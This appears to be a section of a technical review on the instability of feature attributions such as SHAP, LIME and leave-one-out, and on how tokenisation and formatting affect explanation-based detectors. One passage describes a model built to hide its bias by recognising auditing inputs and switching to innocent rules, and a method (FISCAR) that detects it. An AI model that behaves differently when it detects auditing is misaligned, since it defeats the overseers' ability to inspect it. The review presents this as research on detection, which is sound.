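### How far SHAP explanations drift between runs

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran a fuller test on four tables of data, with models ranging from single decision trees to an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. One random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, controlled the training of the model, and another controlled which background rows SHAP drew. Changing only the SHAP seed shows how much variation comes from the explanation method, and changing only the training seed shows how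 much comes from the model. Each comparison used five runs and 100 background rows, the number used in many of SHAP's official tutorials.

Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, and the background draw caused more on the two large ones. These effects aren't perfectly separated, because Hwang and colleagues could not fix the seed Kernel SHAP uses to sample subsets of features. But they allowed up to 1,024 subsets, enough to cover every subset of eight or ten features, so this should affect only German Credit, whose 16 features have 65,536 subsets.

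To judge whether a difference between two runs is large, they compared it with the difference between two random explanations. For rankings, they took a shared order and shuffled it with a Mallows model, in which heavier shuffles are less likely. They calculated the average distance between shuffled lists at a range of settings, and used the smallest as the threshold. For distances, they used a Dirichlet model, which divides a fixed total $T = 0.4$ at random among $d$ features. The reference distance, which is the root-mean-square distance between two such divisions, works out as

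$$D_{\text{ref}} = T\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\kappa}\Big[1 - \frac{s^2}{m} - \frac{(1-s)^2}{d-m}\Big]}$$

where $m$ is the number of dominant features, $s$ is the share of the total they receive, and a larger $\kappa$ means less randomness. The table shows how often two runs on the FT-Transformer differed by more than each threshold.

| Data | Rows | Features | Straight-line distance | Top three features |
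|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 0% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 0% | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 0% | 49% |

The zeros are partly due to the large reference distance. With illustrative values of ten features, three dominant ones that hold 80 percent of the total, and $\kappa = 9$, the formula gives a reference distance of 0.16. On Give Me Some Credit, SHAP scores computed from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from scores computed with the full training data. Hwang and colleagues did not adjust the total of 0.4 for each input, so such a threshold can be far too loose for inputs with small scores.

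The changes in the top three features are harder to dismiss. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed between two runs on the FT-Transformer in 42.9 percent of comparisons. On German Credit and Diabetes, the usual leading feature stayed first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs, so the changes there mostly affected the lower places. A better method of choosing the background rows, CTE (compress then explain), reduced the rate of differing leading features on Give Me Some Credit to 32.0 percent.

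Another option is to summarise the data with K-Means, which groups similar rows and uses the centre of each group as background. The scores then barely change between runs, but they can differ consistently from those computed on the full data. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three in 78 to 90 percent of K-Means explanations differed from the full-data top three by more than the threshold. For the decision tree, the figure was 89 percent with K-Means and 6 percent with random rows. Hwang and colleagues point out that a summarised background changes what SHAP measures, so the difference is not simply an error.

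Explanations can also be unstable when the model is confident. Predictions with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 generally had less stable explanations than those above 0.9 or below 0.1, which fits the argument about decision boundaries. But on Give Me Some Credit, several types of model had less stable explanations for the confident predictions. Hwang and colleagues think confident predictions can have small feature scores with small gaps between them, so a little noise reorders the list. A detector based on top features could therefore flag a benign input that is far from any decision boundary.

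### Correlated features and an impossibility result

Retraining can change an explanation without changing the predictions, and correlated features make this more likely. Suppose two columns of a table are identical. Depending on small random differences in training, a model might use only the first column, only the second, or the average of both. The predictions are the same in all three cases, but SHAP with random background rows gives all the credit to the first column, all of it to the second, or half to each, respectively.

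Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can get around this. They ask for three properties:

- A faithful ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ more importance.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

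The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, which holds when, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first more importance and another that gives the second more. In a credit model, income and debt-to-income ratio could be two such features. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say income, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for every model. But some model gives debt-to-income ratio more importance, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in the Lean proof language.

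They say all three properties can hold together only if the features are uncorrelated, training always produces the same model, or the algorithm has a built-in preference among the features. Their remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. It averages the SHAP importances of many separately trained models and reports a tie where features are interchangeable. They found that fewer than 1 percent of rankings flipped when DASH used at least 25 models.

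The severity varies with the type of model. For boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of the ones before, their theory predicts that the dominant feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of its partner, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but they measured 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. In random forests, where each tree trains independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

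The theorem is about retraining, whereas a detector usually monitors one trained model. It also concerns a feature's overall importance across a dataset, not its score for one input. It therefore doesn't limit how well a detector can work today, but it does suggest that the detector's threshold may no longer be suitable after the owner retrains the model, even if the predictions hardly change. The theorem doesn't apply directly to text, since words don't form fixed columns with a known correlation.

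### Ordinary edits to text

A detector for text also has to tolerate typing errors and rewording. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured how often such edits change the word that leave-one-out ranks highest. They swapped or deleted characters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted or locally shuffled words, and translated whole texts into German and back. For the character and word edits, they changed 5, 10 or 20 percent of the text. They tested six models on 200 texts from each of SST-2, AG News and IMDB, making 64,800 comparisons in total.

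Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, are encoders, which read a whole text at once and are common in classifiers. The other four are decoders, which predict the next token and are used in chatbots. Zhang and colleagues turned the decoders into classifiers by prompting them for a label and reading the probability of each answer.

| Model | Parameters | Top word changed | Top word changed, same label | Label unchanged |
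|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% | 47.1% | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% | 46.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% | 98.5% |

The encoders almost never changed their label, but the explanation's top word changed in nearly half the comparisons. The detectors in the previous section protect classifiers of this kind. Although they don't rely on the top word alone, the result suggests that ordinary typing errors can also change the detectors' signals a good deal. Zhang and colleagues report that auditors objected to the encoders' explanations in HR and financial screening because correcting a typo could change the reason given for a risk flag.

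The type of edit mattered more than the average suggests. Deleting words changed the encoders' top word in 83 percent of comparisons and shuffling changed it in 69 percent, but synonyms and back-translation changed it in only about 3 percent. These averages imply a rate of roughly 60 percent for typing errors. Some edits were heavier than is typical, since few real messages are missing a fifth of their characters.

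Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their decoders are also far larger than their encoders, so they can't tell how much of the decoders' advantage comes from design and how much from size. The way they handle ties may also contribute. If a model is so confident that removing any single word changes nothing, every word scores the same and the tie-breaking rule picks the leftmost word each time, which would count as a perfectly stable explanation.

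They also compared leave-one-out with LIME on 180 cases using BERT and SST-2. The top word changed in 58.9 percent of cases with leave-one-out and 74.4 percent with LIME. LIME's random sampling may account for part of the gap, but they did not rerun LIME on unchanged texts to check.

### Does instability predict ordinary mistakes?

If unstable explanations are a sign of fragility, they should also appear when a model is about to make a mistake with no attacker involved. The figures from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check on a related question, whether the top word changes when the label does. If the averages in the table all cover the same cases, the two are linked, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen changed its top word in about 69 percent of the comparisons where its label changed and in 12.5 percent of the others.

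The link is of little use as an alarm because labels rarely change. By the same arithmetic, the label changed in only about 18 percent of the cases where Qwen's top word changed. For BERT the share was about 2 percent, so an alarm triggered by every change in its top word would wrongly signal a label change about 98 percent of the time.

*Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) compared how noisy text affects accuracy and explanations. The study added seven kinds of noise to posts and film reviews, and ran five language models on them with four gradient-based attribution methods. It measured stability as the correlation between the attribution of the original text and that of a copy in which 5 percent of the words were noisy. Synonyms and keyboard slips had little effect on either accuracy or attributions. Mask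 tokens and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, did more damage to both.

This supports a link between unstable explanations and mistakes, but only at the level of noise types and models. Marjanović and colleagues did not test whether the texts with unstable attributions were the ones a model got wrong. They suggest that instability could be a useful extra signal where a model is overconfident. For example, BERT's accuracy fell steeply on leetspeak while its measured uncertainty hardly rose.

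Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, makes the stronger claim that SHAP explanations often drift before a credit model's performance falls, and so could give early warning of it. The evidence is thin, because Baviskar reports that the similarity between SHAP scores before and after an attack decreased but gives no figures for it. Performance also fell. In the main test, PGD attacks cut accuracy from 81.3 to 74.3 percent and AUC (here the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter) from 0.735 to 0.658. Even with changes a fifth as large, the AUC fell to about 0.71, so an early warning would have to appear at still smaller changes. All the changes in the study were attacks, so it offers little evidence about ordinary mistakes.

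Tang and colleagues use instability to detect something else, a model that someone has built to hide its bias. Such a model makes biased decisions on real applicants. When it receives the strange, partly filled-in copies that LIME and SHAP create, it recognises them as artificial and switches to harmless rules, so the explanation looks innocent. Their method, FISCAR, reduces each explanation to one number:

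$$V = \sum_{m=1}^{d}\big[f(x) - v(I_m)\big]^2$$

where $I_m$ is the set of the $m$ highest-ranked features and $v(I_m)$ is the average output when the model has only those. FISCAR explains the same input 20 times and flags it if $V$ varies too much. The variation tends to be larger for the deceptive model, possibly because it responds to some of the artificial copies with one set of rules and to others with the other.

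On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, FISCAR caught 96.9 percent of cases with LIME and 97.6 percent with SHAP. On German Credit, it caught 100 percent with LIME and 83.9 percent with SHAP. Tang and colleagues do not report how often it flagged the honest model, and they chose the threshold using examples from both models. Their results show that variation between runs can reveal a dishonest model, but not whether variation predicts an honest model's mistakes.

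### What it costs to average out the noise

The obvious correction is to explain an input several times and keep only what holds up. Gan, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, turned this into a statistical test called MeTFA, which works with any attribution method. MeTFA makes $N$ noisy copies of the input, explains each one, and counts how many of a feature's $N$ scores lie above a chosen threshold. If the feature's median score were exactly at the threshold, each score would be as likely to land above as below, like a coin toss. The chance of at least $k$ scores landing above, for $k$ of at least half of $N$, is then

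$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\,0.5^{N}$$

With five copies, a feature passes at the 5 percent level only if all five scores are above the threshold, which happens by chance about 3 percent of the time ($0.5^5$). Testing in both directions takes at least six copies. Gan and colleagues use ten by default because five leave too few features with a clear result. With ten, a feature needs at least nine scores above the threshold, which happens by chance 1.1 percent of the time. They do not correct for testing many features at once, so several hundred pixels in a 224 by 224 image could pass by luck.

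MeTFA can also produce a smoothed attribution, which averages only the scores inside a confidence interval around the median. On photographs, this cut the variation of RISE, another method based on random masking, from 0.116 to about 0.05. On toxic comments, it cut the variation of LEMNA, an explanation method for recurrent networks, from 0.180 to 0.089. The smoothed maps for RISE were slightly less faithful to the model on clean images. Gan and colleagues caution that MeTFA can't fix major faults in an explanation method, such as giving every feature the same score.

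The price is paid in model calls. The table multiplies the settings in these studies by MeTFA's ten copies.

| Explanation method | Calls for one explanation | Calls for ten |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 200-word text | 201 | 2,010 |
| LIME, image | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| LIME, text | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, 100 background rows, 1,024 subsets | 102,400 | 1,024,000 |

Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics card to explain 9,000 credit decisions once with Kernel SHAP, or about ten seconds each. Larger models are steadier, but every call takes more compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leave-one-out explanation takes 64 times as much compute with a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters as with BERT, and 636 times as much with one of 70 billion.

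Another problem is that MeTFA adds noise to the input, so it averages away the model's sensitivity to small changes along with the randomness of the explanation method. A detector needs to measure that sensitivity. Marjanović and colleagues saw a similar effect with SmoothGrad, whose attributions were steady under most kinds of noise but did not show where each model was weak. To preserve the signal, a detector could explain the unchanged input several times to measure the explanation method's own variation, explain several perturbed copies, and count only the additional variation. With LIME's default setting for text, ten explanations of each kind would take 100,000 model calls per text, compared with 21 for GPS.

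## How tokenisation and formatting affect legitimate text

Repeating an explanation averages out the noise from random sampling, but not the effects of tokenisation. A tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens, splits the same string the same way every time, so ten explanations of one text all use the same split. If an odd spelling or layout makes the scores of a benign text look abnormal, they will still look abnormal after averaging.

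Splitting the same text into different tokens can alter an instability measure in three ways. It changes which tokens receive scores, so two lists of scores no longer match up. It changes the number of tokens, which affects sums and averages. It can also change the model's output.

### Why unusual text breaks into more tokens

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build this vocabulary, starts from single characters or bytes and a large sample of text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split a new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order. Words that were common in the sample usually become single tokens, while rarer strings are usually split into several.

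Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, give examples of how small language models split words. Mistral 7B's tokeniser has a single token for "Hollywood" but splits "hollywood" into "hol", "ly" and "wood". It splits "unexceptional" into "une", "x", "ception" and "al", while "ordinary" is one token. The pieces don't always match the meaningful parts of a word. For example, "genders" becomes "g" and "enders". Some pieces may also be rare. Pawar and colleagues cite work on under-trained tokens, which a model saw so seldom in training that their embeddings stay close to those of unused tokens.

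Tokenisers also tend to split typing errors, rare names, code identifiers and log timestamps, because these contain character sequences that were uncommon in the sample. Delaunay (2026) notes in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* that tokenisers often split medical terms and blood pressure readings such as 68/40. Spacing also affects the tokens, because many tokenisers store a space as part of the token that follows it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1's vocabulary, in which "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space before it is token 423.

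Tokenisers can split ordinary text in a whole language into many small pieces, as they can with a rare name. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, measured the average number of tokens per word in parallel texts. Qwen3 8B's tokeniser split Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and six other languages almost into single characters, so ordinary writing in those languages is as fragmented for the model as badly garbled English.

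The following sentence, shown in two formats, illustrates how a small formatting change can alter the way text is split into tokens. The table uses Mistral's tokens for "Hollywood" and "hollywood", and assumes that each of the other nine words, all common, is a single token.

| Format | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| the best film that Hollywood has made in ten years | the, best, film, that, Hollywood, has, made, in, ten, years | 10 |
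| the best film that hollywood has made in ten years | the, best, film, that, hol, ly, wood, has, made, in, ten, years | 12 |

### Scores that no longer match up

Suppose a classifier gives "Hollywood" a score of 0.30 and "best" a score of 0.20 in the capitalised sentence. In the lower-case sentence, "hol", "ly" and "wood" get 0.10 each and "best" keeps its 0.20. (The scores in this section's worked examples are invented.) Each word's total score is the same in both formats, but "best" is now the top-scoring token.

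The distance between the two lists of scores is undefined because one has ten entries and the other twelve. Cutting the longer list to ten would compare the score of "has" with that of "ly" and the score of "made" with that of "wood". Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) describe the general problem in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*. A perturbation can change an explanation indirectly by changing the prediction, but it also changes the explanation directly if it alters the number or position of tokens. They call separating the two effects a major challenge.

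Switching to whole words does not remove the problem if words are compared by position. Zhang and colleagues, who found that ordinary edits often changed the top word, define that word by its position in the text. Deleting 5 percent of the words in a 200-word review removes ten. If the top word survives and is equally likely to be anywhere in the review, the chance that all ten deletions come after it, leaving its position unchanged, is 1 in 11. Their formula, applied literally, would therefore record a change in 91 percent of such comparisons, even if the same word always stayed on top.

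This might explain part of the 83 percent rate for word deletion with BERT and RoBERTa. It doesn't fit the larger decoder models' rate of only about 20 percent, unless the study's code matched the words themselves or the decoders' scores were often tied, so that the leftmost word ranked first before and after the edit. In the same study, the five highest-scoring tokens before and after an edit had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.60 to 0.62 for BERT and RoBERTa and 0.85 to 0.89 for the decoders. So the encoders' explanations do seem less stable, though the 83 percent is probably too high.

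### Sums and averages that depend on the token count

The GPS detector masks words one at a time and measures how far each masking moves the average of the model's last-layer vectors over all tokens. In a ten-word text with one token per word, each word supplies 1/10 of the average. If one word splits into four tokens, the text has 13 tokens and that word supplies 4/13, or 31 percent. Lower-case "hollywood" in the table splits into three tokens, so it supplies 3/12, or 25 percent.

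These fractions are based only on token counts. They don't account for the mask token's own vector, differences in the length or direction of the vectors, or how masking a word changes the vectors of the other words.

A toy version of the cosine distance shows why the fractions may understate the effect. Let the nine other tokens and the mask token all have the same vector, and let each of the $k$ pieces of the masked word have a second vector, of equal length and perpendicular to the first. The distance between the original and masked averages is then

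$$s = 1 - \frac{9}{\sqrt{81 + k^2}}$$

which is 0.006 for one piece, 0.051 for three and 0.086 for four. The word's share of the average roughly triples when it goes from one piece to four, but the distance becomes 14 times as large. Real vectors are much less tidy, since those of neighbouring tokens tend to resemble each other, so actual shifts would be smaller. For comparison, Tuck and Verma's mean shifts were 0.014 for benign texts and 0.028 for attacked ones.

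The effect nearly disappears in a longer text. With 199 other tokens, a word split into four pieces gives a toy distance of only 0.0002. A short benign message with one odd name is therefore more likely to trigger a false alarm than a long review with the same name.

Both summing and averaging are used to combine token scores into a word score, and the choice can also change which word ranks as more important. If the four pieces of "unexceptional" score 0.05, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.25, their sum is 0.60 and their average is 0.15. A one-token word that scores 0.30 would rank below "unexceptional" by the sum and above it by the average.

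Dispersion measures depend on the token count too. In a ten-token text where one word scores 0.60 and the other nine score 0.02, the interquartile range is zero because it ignores the top quarter of the scores. If the important word splits into four tokens of 0.15 each, those tokens make up more than a quarter of the text, and the interquartile range rises to 0.13. The total score is unchanged, but a detector that measured dispersion over tokens could flag the second version and pass the first. TextDefense avoids this error because it scores whole words.

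### Retokenisation as a clean test of the model

Retokenisation can show how much the tokens matter by themselves because it splits the same text into different tokens, whereas a typo changes the text as well. A vocabulary usually allows many valid splits of a string, but the tokeniser always returns the same one, called the canonical split. A researcher can instead feed the model an alternative, such as "Holly" and "wood" for "Hollywood", if both are in the vocabulary.

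Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, did this with OLMo-2 7B, an open language model for which training checkpoints are available. They gave it programming problems under different splits and recorded the vector of the prompt's last token at each layer. Writing $\mathbf{h}_\ell^0$ for that vector at layer $\ell$ under the canonical split and $\mathbf{h}_\ell^\mu$ for the one under an alternative, they measured the displacement

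$$\mathbf{x}_\ell^\mu = \mathbf{h}_\ell^\mu - \mathbf{h}_\ell^0$$

and computed its average and variance over many alternatives. Both fell substantially as training went on, although the model had seen only canonical splits. Jain and colleagues call this an emergent symmetry, because the model increasingly treats different splits of one string alike. The symmetry is incomplete, since neither figure fell to zero.

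In the last layer, the average displacement grew during training instead of shrinking, including for typos. That layer differs from the one before it only by a normalisation step, so the growth may partly reflect a change of scale. It still matters for detectors such as GPS, which takes its embedding from the last layer. But GPS protects much smaller classifiers and averages over all tokens, so the finding may not apply to it.

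The remaining sensitivity also affected the model's answers. Jain and colleagues split each problem into tokens in several ways, had the model produce its most likely answer to each version, and counted the problem as solved if any answer was correct. Trying more splits solved more problems, as sampling more random answers to one prompt does. The method solved some programming tasks that ordinary sampling missed, but it could do worse on easy problems. Since the model always chose its most likely output, the different answers can only have come from the different splits.

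Earlier work had found that models were largely unaffected by how English text was split into tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether this holds beyond English, using three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. They drew alternative splits at random with five seeds. The table gives the average relative performance loss compared with the canonical split.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
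|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Random splits did more harm in languages that the tokeniser already breaks into more pieces. Within English, too, questions with more tokens per word were more likely to go wrong under a random split, even after controlling for whether the model answered them correctly under the canonical one. The averages for the 27 languages leave out nine of the most fragmented, which Qwen's tokeniser reduces almost to characters, because they leave little room for alternative splits.

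Random splits are a harsh test because they usually break up most of the text, whereas a typo breaks up one word. If every substring of a five-letter word were a token, the word would have 16 possible splits, with an average of three pieces each. These losses are better treated as evidence that the split matters, and matters more in some languages, than as estimates of the losses on ordinary messages.

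### Split words, stray spaces and reworded prompts

Pawar and colleagues looked for the same effect in text that nobody had altered. They gave every input a penalty for its split words and compared the inputs that a model got right with those it got wrong. Their most successful penalty, for a word $w$ in $k$ pieces $t_1, \dots, t_k$, is

$$\mathrm{CP}(w) = \frac{c_w}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1 - P(t_i \mid \text{the text before } t_i)\big)$$

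where $P$ is the probability that the model itself gives to each piece, and $c_w$ is 2 for verbs, common nouns, adjectives and adverbs and 1 for other words. They tested seven tasks with four models, which makes 28 combinations. Taking the highest penalty in each input, wrong answers had significantly higher penalties than right ones in 17 of the 28. Chance alone would produce one or two.

A plain count of split words reached significance in 12 combinations. The improvement from 12 to 17 may not be due to tokenisation, because $P$ is low whenever a word is surprising, and surprising words may make a question harder however the tokeniser splits them. The penalty was not significant for any model on two of the seven tasks, mathematical reasoning and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pawar and colleagues describe bad tokenisation as a weak cause of errors, one of many, and say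 they have established only a correlation.

*Mind the Gap* examines how a single space affects a language model's score on multiple-choice questions. Researchers often end the prompt with "Answer:" and read the probabilities of the option letters as the next token. They can add a space to the end of the prompt and read the bare letter, or omit the space and read the token that contains both space and letter. The text looks the same to a person either way. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.47 percent with the bare letter and 63.93 percent with the combined token.

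The combined token also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, fell from 2.58 to 0.50 for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose for all 15 models tested, significantly in all but two cases. The gain on MMLU was usually between 0.5 and 2.5 points, but Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage.

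One variant suggests that the token, not the layout, is responsible. When numbers replace letters, the tokeniser separates the space from the digit in both formats, so the model receives the same sequence and scores 62.21 percent in both. The effect on accuracy also largely disappeared when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering (69.64 against 70.11 percent, not a significant difference). A classifier that computes one probability directly from the prompt, as most attribution methods require, can't reduce the effect this way.

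Larger and more recent models also react to surface changes. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as the open models. Paraphrases written by a language model did little harm and sometimes helped. This is consistent with broken-up tokens being part of the problem, since a fluent paraphrase uses ordinary words, but a typo can also remove information that the model needs.

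Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested how four large commercial models from 2026 responded to changes that shouldn't matter. Each model chose between a 50% chance of 20 units of a fictional currency and a certain payment of 5 to 15 units. They estimated the certain payment at which each model was indifferent, then varied the order of the options, the answer format and the presentation of the payments. They also tried 37 rewordings of the prompt and 31 versions with an irrelevant sentence added. The table shows the largest difference in the indifference point that each kind of change produced, so higher numbers mean less stability.

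| Model | Option order | Payments shown together or separately | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewriting the prompt changed Opus 5's results by 0.86 units, even after the researchers excluded the most variable fifth of the versions, but hardly changed the other three models' results. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure spread, so Opus 5's larger figure means it was the least stable.

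Near-perfect stability on this task may not extend to others. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate the gamble's average payout, which is 10. In realistic scenarios with no such calculation, small changes to the prompt affected the models' choices more. Judging whether a customer's message is a complaint is closer to those scenarios than to the gamble.

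### From outputs to attributions

All of these studies measured answers, probabilities or internal vectors. None of them computed an attribution, so the step from a sensitive model to an unstable explanation is an inference. For leave-one-out, a line of algebra shows what it requires. Let $x'$ be the same text as $x$ under another split, and let $x_{(i)}$ and $x'_{(i)}$ be the copies without word $i$. The word's score changes by

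$$\phi_i(x') - \phi_i(x) = \big[f(x') - f(x)\big] - \big[f(x'_{(i)}) - f(x_{(i)})\big]$$

If the new split lowers the probability of both the full text and the shortened copy by 0.04, the score doesn't change. If it lowers only one of them by 0.04, the score changes by 0.04. An attribution can also change while the output for the full text stays the same, because the outputs for the shortened copies change. Output sensitivity therefore makes unstable scores more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

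Zhang and colleagues' comparison of encoders and decoders directly measured how edits to text affect explanations, as did an earlier paper by Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*. They used Integrated Gradients to explain a RoBERTa classifier's predictions on 872 sentences from film reviews, then searched for small edits that would change the explanation but not the label. For misspellings, they targeted the word with the highest score, replacing it with a common human misspelling from a list or, if the list had none, with a typo that hits a neighbouring key.

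| Edit | Explanation changed substantially, same label | Words changed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 86.0% | 1.8 |
| Synonym | 67.1% | 1.6 |
| Different form of the same word | 39.5% | 2.0 |
| Deleting low-scoring words | 32.1% | 3.0 |

For most misspelled sentences, the cosine similarity between the old and new scores was only around 0.4. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that a misspelled word loses its importance and that the scores spread out over the other words. Tokenisation could contribute, because a misspelled word is usually split into more tokens, and they averaged token scores to score a word. The 86 percent is a worst case, because the search selected for damaging misspellings and started with the most important word, so a typing error in a random place would do less.

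Neither study separates tokenisation from the other effects of an edit. A cleaner test would compute attributions for several splits of one unchanged string, sum the scores within each word, and compare the totals with those from the canonical split. Any difference would come from how the model responds to the split or how the attribution method handles it. Jain and colleagues' method already produces the alternative splits.

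### Scoring words instead of tokens

The usual remedy is to report one score per word, phrase or sentence, so that the units stay the same when the tokeniser splits the text differently. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to do this. The indirect method adds up token scores, which works for SHAP and Integrated Gradients because their scores sum to the change in the model's output. The direct method removes whole words or sentences at a time, so tokens never receive their own scores.

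Adding up token scores to get word scores can give different results from scoring whole words directly. Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 if the whole phrase "not unexceptional" is present and 0 if any part is missing. If "not" is one token and "unexceptional" is four, all five tokens are equally necessary, so SHAP gives each of them 0.2. Adding these up gives 0.2 for "not" and 0.8 for "unexceptional". The direct method treats the phrase as two equally necessary words and gives each 0.5. Adding up token scores therefore gives a stable set of units, but the scores can still depend on how many tokens each word contains.

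The direct method also avoids feeding the model broken words. Captum, an explanation library from Meta, lets users choose their own units for this reason. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* that removing "Palm" from "Palm Coast" leaves a city name unlike any in Florida, and that a tokeniser may split "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Users can group the tokens of a city name, or a name and its matching pronoun, and remove them together. In a log line, the natural unit might be a whole timestamp or identifier. Delaunay removes whole words in his main tests and single tokens in a secondary one, to check whether using words loses information about the model.

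Indirect grouping needs rules for finding where words begin and end, and these rules can fail. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up SHAP scores using the tokeniser's word markers, then repairs words that have run together, such as "tuesdayQuoting". One repair rule splits a string after common endings such as "day" or "ing" if the next letters could start a new word, so it might also split "daylight". In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), SHAP's built-in merging of tokens sometimes left scores on fragments of words. Code, identifiers and languages written without spaces are harder to group because it isn't obvious what counts as a word.

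Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same multi-sentence texts and found that the highest-ranked sentences varied less between runs than the highest-ranked tokens. Part of the reason is that a text of 200 tokens has about $10^{60}$ subsets for SHAP to sample from, while the same text split into ten sentences has only 1,024, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all. However, a detector that ranks sentences is less precise, because it can't single out one altered word within a sentence, and it can't compare sentences in a one-sentence message.

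Grouping tokens into words also can't change how the model itself responds to a different split. GPS already ranks and masks whole words, but the embedding it monitors is an average over tokens, so a different split can still change it.

### A limit on how fine an explanation can be

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, give a theoretical reason for choosing larger units when an explanation method samples masked copies, as LIME and Kernel SHAP do. They treat each copy as a message over a noisy line. If $k$ of $d$ features matter, identifying which ones takes

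$$H = \log_2\binom{d}{k}$$

bits of information. Each query to the model can supply at most a certain number of bits, $C$, so $T$ queries supply at most $TC$. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if $H$ exceeds $TC$, the chance of naming the wrong features approaches certainty as the problem grows, whatever algorithm does the fitting. For a fixed number of queries there is thus a critical resolution, beyond which finer units make a reliable explanation impossible.

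If three words matter in a 20-word text, there are 1,140 possible sets of three, so finding the right one takes about 10 bits of information. If every word splits into three tokens, an explainer that treats tokens as separate features has to find nine out of 60. That takes about 34 bits, and more than three times as many queries if each query gives the same amount of information. Grouping the tokens back into words brings this back to 10 bits. An explainer that works with tokens and keeps its usual number of queries gives noisier explanations for more fragmented texts, and repeated runs may disagree even without an attacker.

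They tested the idea on a photograph of an astronaut, using a simulated model that added up the brightness of the face and some random noise. With 300 queries, the recovered explanation matched the true one well when the picture had far fewer than 150 segments, but the match worsened quickly as the number of segments approached 300. The simulated model is linear apart from the noise, so it fits the theory better than a real classifier would. They extend the idea to tokens by argument, without an experiment.

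The limit also depends on noise. A classifier usually gives the same output for the same copy, so in practice most of the noise is the error from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear one, which Karakaya and Ercetin treat as random. The limit does not apply to short texts, for which Kernel SHAP can evaluate every subset and return exact scores. It matters most for long, fragmented inputs when few queries are allowed.

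### Training models on more than one split

A more basic remedy is to make the model less sensitive to how words are split into tokens. *StochasTok* (2025) trains language models on varied splits of the same words instead of only the canonical one. These models gave much more consistent continuations when a prompt was split differently, while a conventionally trained model quickly broke down. Successive layers moved the different versions of a word closer to a common representation.

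Existing models can get some of the same benefit from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned their models on several splits of each text and recovered part of the lost performance. Fine-tuning on English alone also helped in other languages, though sampling a wide variety of splits worked best. This should reduce a detector's instability on fragmented benign text, but the owner would have to set its thresholds again, as after any retraining.

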